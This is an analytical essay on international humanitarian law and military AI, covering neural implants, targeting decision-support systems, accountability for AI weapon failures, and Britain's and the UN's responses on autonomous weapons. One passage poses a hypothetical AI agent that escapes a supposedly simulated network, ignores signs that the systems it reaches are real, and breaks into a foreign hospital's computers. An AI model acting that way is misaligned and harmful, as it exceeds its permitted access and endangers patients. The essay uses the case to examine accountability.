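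Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, considered two devices that work in the other direction, from the brain to a machine gun. One fires when the soldier deliberately imagines pressing a button, which Koecke thinks can be lawful. The other fires as soon as the brain reacts to a target, 250 to 500 milliseconds after the soldier sees it and before he or she is aware of it. Koecke concludes that the second is unlawful because the soldier cannot veto the shot. The soldier in *Cyborg Soldiers* is a difficult case for any test based on conscious choice, because he or she fires deliberately but for a reason the machine supplied.

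Such a device also complicates weapons review. Lawyers normally think of a weapon as a tool that serves human intentions, but this device can affect those intentions. Lubell and Al-Khateeb thought an interface that only monitors health for medical care would not need a review, but one that alerts soldiers to threats may need one that covers how reliable its alerts are.

Implants also make surrender harder. A soldier cannot put down an implant as they could a rifle, and a wounded prisoner's implant may keep transmitting what the prisoner sees and hears. A soldier could also pretend to surrender while using the implant to call in a strike. That could be perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming the law's protection. If armies come to expect this, they may stop treating anyone with a suspected implant as hors de combat. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest that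 surrendering soldiers declare the implant and show that it is off, and that the enemy have a way to check that it is not transmitting. They expect this check to be the hardest part, because armies will want to keep the technology secret.

Commanders might take on more liability. If data from soldiers' brains gave early signs of a war crime, a commander could be liable for failing to prevent it. A commander who could stimulate a soldier's brain remotely might be as responsible as one who gave a direct order, while the soldier might be less to blame.

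In a 2025 ICRC blog post about brain-computer interfaces and the law, Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, suggested that interfaces that only monitor the brain could help with accountability. They could record a soldier's stress and mental load, which might help investigators distinguish an error from deliberate misconduct. Gielas accepts that this would seriously intrude on soldiers' mental privacy. The recordings would also be weak evidence on their own, since someone can be under great stress and still mean to kill a civilian.

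### Decision support in actual targeting

Ordinary software can have a milder version of the same effect on a person at a desk. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the two kinds of system in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only when a person acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person can become a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends, which would weaken that safeguard. Armed forces also use decision support in more phases of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons, so it has more opportunities to go wrong.

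Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that these systems merely assist people. Using reports of Israeli practice since October 2023 as a case study, they argue that the systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, and could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. JUSTICE, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, presents the Israeli side, describing standard procedures for approving attacks that include several steps to confirm that a target is military and to reduce harm to civilians. It also acknowledges the objection that the systems suggest targets too quickly for proper precautions.

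Both accounts could be accurate. A procedure with five checks protects people if an officer has an hour to complete them, but not if 40 more targets are waiting. The most useful evidence would be how long reviewers spend on each target and how often they reject one, but armed forces have little incentive to publish it.

The Maven Smart System is the American military's most widely fielded system of this kind, according to CSET's *Remarks for the Panel “The Moral Challenges of AI and War”*, by a former servicemember who studies it at Georgetown University. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* cites an investigation by *The Independent* and Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed when American forces bombed a target in Iraq in 2024. The investigators identified him as the first publicly known victim of an airstrike in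 which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. This does not prove that the AI caused his death, but it suggests that outsiders rarely learn what part software played in a strike, which makes Lubell's concern about the early stages difficult to test.

There is less evidence on decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, take up the 2018 article's distinction between automated self-defence and AI that advises leaders. They cite reports that a security consultancy and contractors working with US special forces have already tested AI that tries to anticipate enemy attacks. Their new worry is that, because language models sound human, leaders may credit them with judgement they lack and defer to them even more. Better models would not necessarily solve this, because officials have even less reason to check a model that is usually right, and may be out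 of practice when it is wrong.

Lubell gave a keynote in The Hague on 12 October 2023 titled "AI in Critical Decisions: is Human Judgment a Legal Requirement?". The published materials for the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023) include the title and a biography but no abstract, so they do not show how he answered the question. His work under the 2025 Johns Hopkins grant may provide an answer.

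### Who answers for a mistake

Lubell thinks accountability for AI weapons is simpler than people have made it seem. He treats the AI as a tool, so nobody needs to work out how to hold a machine responsible. When something goes wrong, the state has a duty to investigate, as it would with any other weapon. He co-led a five-year project with the ICRC that produced guidelines on investigating violations of IHL.

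Suppose an AI-driven weapon destroys an ambulance. Investigators would look at how the commander used it. A commander who meant to harm civilians, or knowingly ignored the operating instructions, is responsible. If the commander did nothing wrong, the fault may be mechanical, and Lubell reminded the committee that it could be a loose wire. If the hardware was sound, they would check whether the software had a design flaw or had met a situation that was new to it. If they still cannot explain the failure, the armed forces must take the weapon out of use, and anyone who knowingly keeps using it is accountable. State responsibility applies whether or not any individual is to blame.

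Hinds objected that most legal systems require intent for a criminal conviction, while a system that keeps learning may do something no human intended. The system might not have malfunctioned, since the result could be an "optimisation" by its own measure. She also doubted that investigators could trace a fault in the code to a person, because many programmers work on a system and each may see only a small part of it. She mentioned a proposal, which she associated with SIPRI, to deem certain people responsible in advance, but left open whether military users would accept that as fair.

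Lubell's procedure answers these objections only in part. If a weapon destroys an ambulance and the failure cannot be explained, the procedure protects the next ambulance, but nobody may be found guilty of destroying the first. He could reply that the same is true when an ordinary missile fails for no known reason. State responsibility does not cover every such case either. Deeks and colleagues wrote that a state must test its algorithms, know their limits and supervise them, but that an algorithm, like a person, may sometimes "get it wrong" without making the state legally responsible.

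The procedure is also easier to apply to a weapon than to advice. A missile that veers off course has obviously failed. But when an analyst approves a target that software wrongly recommended, the file contains a human decision, so investigators may blame the analyst and look no further. The software would then stay in use, and the analyst would take the blame for an error they may have had no realistic chance of catching.

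### Narrow tools and the agents of 2026

Lubell said that the same basic mechanisms should work "so long as we are sticking with narrow AI systems", meaning systems that people build for a particular task. They might not work for AI that sets its own tasks and carries them out. He suggested that the question of holding machines accountable might arise in 20 to 50 years. Murray also expected military AI to stay narrow for the foreseeable future.

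The leading AI systems of 2026 are not narrow in that sense, because the same model can write software, analyse documents and operate a computer for hours on one instruction. Armed forces want to use such agents. According to LexBlog, the US defence department's AI strategy includes an "Agent Network" project for battle management and decision support.

In a hypothetical case, an army asks an AI agent to practise attacking a copy of an enemy network and tells it that everything it can reach is simulated. But someone has mistakenly left the copy connected to the internet. The agent gets onto the internet, ignores signs that the systems there are real, and breaks into a foreign hospital's computers.

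People set the task, so the agent is not quite the self-directed machine that Lubell had in mind. But the agent chose the steps that caused the harm, which makes it hard to describe as a tool executing a function. An agent that searches for targets would also have to choose its own steps.

Lubell's procedure would still be useful here. Investigators could find the human error (the stray connection) and might also find a fault in the agent's behaviour. But two parts of it become harder. Operating instructions cannot list everything an agent might try, so it is less clear when a commander has broken them. And an army that relies on one model for logistics, intelligence and planning will be very reluctant to withdraw it after a single unexplained failure.

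State responsibility holds up better. Deeks and colleagues argued that a state is responsible for its algorithms as it is for its human agents, including agents who exceed their authority. On that view, the army's government could not escape responsibility for the hospital break-in by showing that nobody had ordered it.

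## Whether military AI needs a new treaty

Lubell's preference for guidance over a treaty depends on several claims, and it is possible to accept some without the others. In the transcript of the March 2023 hearing, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), they are scattered across answers to different members. Put in order, they are roughly these:

1. Anyone who calls for new law implies that the present law has a gap, and others can exploit that gap during the years it takes to agree a treaty.
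2. Existing IHL already forbids most of what people fear from these weapons.
3. States will not give up AI altogether, because it is too useful and they expect their enemies to use it.
4. Any treaty they did agree would be as general as the statements they already make.
5. What is missing is therefore guidance on what human involvement means for each technology and each stage of the targeting cycle.

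Lubell made one concession, which is that states may legitimately choose to write new law for ethical reasons.

### Whether calling for new law concedes a gap

Hinds partly agreed. She said that the ICRC rarely asks for new rules, for the reason Lubell gave, and that existing IHL already limits autonomous weapons and prohibits some of them. The ICRC made an exception because states had discussed these weapons in the CCW for nearly ten years and still disagreed about what the existing rules require. Hinds said that such disagreements come up in every expert discussion of IHL and that they matter. If two armies read a rule differently, they will give civilians different protection, even if both obey it in good faith.

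Lubell called the rules very general and said that "things break down" when people try to apply them to specifics. He and Hinds largely agree about the problem. Lubell would clarify the rules, but Hinds was wary of doing that in the CCW because states that prefer a looser reading would have to agree to the text, and the result could be the lowest common denominator. A weak restatement might be worse than a weak treaty, since it would lower a standard that everyone thought they already had.

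But the CCW works by consensus, so the same reluctant states could also weaken a treaty negotiated there. Hinds's objection is strongest against guidance that all states must approve and weaker against guidance that experts write on their own authority, such as the guidelines on investigations that Lubell produced with the ICRC.

Negotiating a new treaty could suggest that existing law has a gap. If states started negotiating a rule that every loitering weapon must have a recall link, a state whose weapon had no such link and had just hit a clinic could argue that the negotiations prove there is no such duty yet. Drafters can reduce this risk by writing that the treaty leaves existing duties intact. States did something similar in November 2023, when the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons affirmed that international law applies to such weapons, as Lord Clement-Jones pointed out in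 Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament's debates. Article 36 (2023), a campaign group named after the rule on weapons review, urged the British government to accept that new law would be beneficial if it strengthened the application of existing law.

This only partly addresses Lubell's worry, because the state that hit the clinic could still ask why a treaty was needed if the law already required the same thing.

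### Whether states would give up something useful

Lubell thought the ban on chemical weapons had been easier to achieve because people find them so abhorrent. Armed forces are more reluctant to give up technology they find especially useful, and he expected at most some regulation of particular uses of AI. He is probably right about AI as a whole, but the ICRC wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the use of the rest, not ban AI altogether.

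One of Hinds's precedents fits that proposal well because states gave up only one use of a very useful technology. A 1995 CCW protocol prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

Lord Browne thought the debate was really about arms control, and he made the broader point that states have sometimes renounced weapons they could have used in line with IHL. For example, most states gave up anti-personnel mines, although an army can lawfully lay them in a fenced and marked strip along a border. Lubell's only real answer was that AI is too useful to compare with weapons that states have banned completely. Recent events partly support him, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban treaty over the threat from Russia. Earl Attlee saw the same pressure in Ukraine, where both sides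 jam each other's drones. In the Lords debate of April 2024, he said that without a treaty, a country fighting for survival would have to use drones that can find and attack targets on their own.

Lord Browne also warned Lubell about waiting too long. Parliament was about to spend about six months catching up with technologies whose risks it had ignored, partly through the Online Safety Bill, and he did not want to repeat the mistake with weapons. Lubell replied that the law for weapons already exists. The distinction is fair, since armies have had to follow IHL all along, while social media companies had few comparable duties. But timing still matters, because once an army has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its soldiers to rely on them, it will resist limits it might have accepted earlier.

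Lord Browne argued in a May 2022 speech that international regulation was needed partly to give industry guidance. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, has quoted the speech.

Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked what good a treaty would do if Vladimir Putin ignored it. Hinds answered that whether states follow IHL does not depend on whether their enemies do. She added that a treaty can influence states that never join, because its rules may become customary law. That can take decades, though, and a state that objects consistently from the start may not be bound by the customary rule. Lubell thought enforcement was a problem for all the laws of war and no reason to stop trying. According to the University of Essex, he also warned that some states and armed groups might pay less attention to the rules, old or new. If so, weak enforcement is no reason to prefer guidance to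 a treaty.

### Whether a treaty would be too vague

A few weeks before the hearing, Britain, the United States and others had submitted draft articles on autonomous weapons to the CCW. Lubell told the committee that even if these became law, they would still rely on phrases such as "context-appropriate human involvement", the British government's term for the human role it requires in the use of AI-enabled weapons. He said that he could list 20 contexts in which the phrase might mean 20 different things, and that no treaty would spell them all out.

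This is a good objection to a treaty based on those drafts, but some treaties are far more specific. The CCW's amended protocol on mines, which Hinds mentioned as part of the convention's good record, has a technical annex with numerical requirements. An anti-personnel mine must give a metal detector a signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. No more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. States could similarly limit how many hours a loitering weapon may search for a target. It is much harder to see what number would describe the proper human role in analysing satellite images.

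The objection is weakest against a ban on ethical grounds, which Lubell accepts that states may choose. A rule that no autonomous weapon may target people does not depend on 20 contexts, although the drafters would have to decide whether attacking a lorry with a driver counts as targeting a person or an object.

### What guidance would have to specify

The British government explained its phrase at some length in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). Ministers wrote that the context includes the system's purpose, its surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of its behaviour. Human involvement means that qualified people use their judgement at many points before, during and after use. A fast air-defence system might therefore act with more autonomy than a weapon in a crowded city. This is sensible, but it gives an officer little practical guidance. Three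 hypothetical cases, with invented numbers, show how much detail is missing.

Lubell asked what the phrase would mean for systems such as SPOTTER and SQUINTER. Suppose an object-detection tool of this kind marks six vehicles under trees as missile launchers. If the army only sends a drone for a closer look, a glance by one analyst may be enough. If the vehicles go on a target list, the guidance would have to specify whether the analyst must study the original image, what second source is necessary, and how many images one person may check in an hour. It should also require a note in the target file that "launcher" was originally the software's label, because the officer who approves the strike three days later may not know. Someone also has to decide whether analysts may use the tool in snow if its developers tested it only in summer.

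If a commander uses a loitering weapon that searches for enemy radars by itself, most of the human judgement has to come before launch. The guidance would have to cover the size of the search area, the length of the flight and how recent the information about civilians must be. A four-hour flight might be acceptable over open sea, but if nobody is watching, 20 minutes might be too long on the edge of a town, where displaced families can move into an empty school in an afternoon.

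The commander also needs to know what to do about jamming. Lubell gave the example of a weapon that destroys itself if it finds nothing lawful to attack, but Hinds said self-deactivation was not enough and a person must be able to intervene. If the enemy cuts the link, one army might program the weapon to crash in a field and another might let it carry on, and each could call its choice context-appropriate.

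One operator cannot approve every attack by a swarm of 40 drones, so the guidance would have to identify the decisions the operator makes for the whole swarm. These might include the area, the type of target and the number of strikes allowed before the swarm must stop and wait for a new order. The army would also have to decide whether drones may pass targets to one another, and what the others should do if a dozen lose contact.

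Earl Attlee gave the Lords a scenario that would be a good test of guidance for swarms, although he was describing an ordinary drone system under an officer's control. A drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while its soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who has read in the intelligence summary that enemy morale is collapsing would realise that the unit has given up, but the drone's software might detect only a large number of tanks. The guidance would have to ensure that someone who knows about the summary sees the pictures and has time to stop the attack.

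If the swarm is too fast for that, the only sound advice is not to use it there, which makes the guidance a prohibition. Britain can impose one on its own forces, but it needs other states' agreement to apply the same limit to them. Lubell's guidance and the ICRC's treaty therefore overlap more than the debate suggests, because anyone who worked through enough of these cases would also have drafted much of what a useful treaty needs.

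### How Britain responded

The Lords committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. It rejected Lubell's advice on definitions because it found that the lack of a definition made it harder for Britain to make policy and take part in international talks. It proposed calling a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it can find, choose and lethally attack a target without further help from its operator, and "partially" autonomous if it has only some autonomy in critical functions, such as identifying or intercepting a target. But the committee agreed with Lubell that a system can be autonomous in some functions and not in others.

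Lubell had also urged the members to look beyond weapons to the whole targeting cycle. Baroness Hodgson of Abinger, one of the members, later told the Lords that they had confined their conversations to lethal weapon systems because time was limited.

The committee called for swift agreement on "an effective international instrument", with Britain in a leading role. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), left open whether this should be a binding treaty or a non-binding clarification of IHL. The second option is close to what Lubell had recommended. In Drone Wars' *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), campaigners noted that the committee's members all came from the core of Britain's political and security establishment, and thought their conclusions were hardly radical.

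The government replied in February 2024 and refused to adopt any definition. Lubell had given the same advice, but ministers added their own concern that campaigners would treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban, which they called a "threat to UK Defence interests". Much like Lubell, they also thought that IHL already provided an effective framework.

The government did less to provide the detail Lubell wanted. The committee had asked for thresholds to determine when software changes would trigger a new weapons review. The government answered that a new review would be appropriate after "material changes", but did not define "material". Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, gave the government "two cheers" in the April debate. He complained that it had not explained how it would set standards for data quality, the interaction between people and machines, and other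 matters.

Speakers in that debate were more divided than the committee's report suggested. Lord Browne compared regulating weapons without a definition to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret. Lord Stevens of Birmingham thought Parliament would make a "category mistake" by regulating AI as a separate class of weapon, which is close to Lubell's view. Lord Hamilton had signed the report but was certain that no international agreement to tighten IHL would follow.

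In November 2024, the Ministry of Defence published the first part of *Dependable AI in Defence*, a policy document the government had promised, as Joint Service Publication 936. It deals mainly with governance, such as who is responsible for an AI project and how staff should assess its risks. This is real progress, but the document covers all defence AI and lacks specific guidance for commanders, such as how long a loitering weapon may fly near a town. Wolf's work on verifying targets is closer to the level of detail that Lubell asked for, but no army has to follow it.

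The armed forces may well have more specific instructions that they keep secret, and Lubell acknowledged in 2023 that a lot was going on that he did not know about. Secret guidance can still protect civilians, but other states cannot learn from it how Britain interprets the law, and outsiders cannot check it. Manufacturers also need to know the requirements early, because adding a recall link to a finished weapon is expensive.

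### Where the UN talks stand

Lubell told the committee that a new binding instrument was "not particularly likely" to come out of the CCW, although he ruled nothing out. In November 2023 the CCW's member states asked their expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. The group agreed on a text in September 2026.

Supporters of a treaty then tried to move from the text to formal negotiations. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had suggested 15 days of talks in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries wanted to finish a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. In 2025, 156 had supported a similar one in the General Assembly's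 First Committee, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

The CCW's review conference met from 16 to 20 November. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the document should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). States have still not settled the question they postponed in 2023.

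Lubell's forecast has therefore been correct so far. His reason, that AI is too useful to ban, is only part of the explanation. Under the consensus rule, a few governments can block what 98 others want, so the outcome in Geneva is weak evidence of what most states would accept.

Lubell also said that other forums might take up the issue. In the 1990s, supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines thought the CCW's protocol was too weak and negotiated a separate treaty outside it. A similar group could now write stricter rules on autonomous weapons, but probably without the United States or Russia. Those two countries would then remain subject only to existing IHL, and the protection of civilians in their wars would still depend on how each interprets it.
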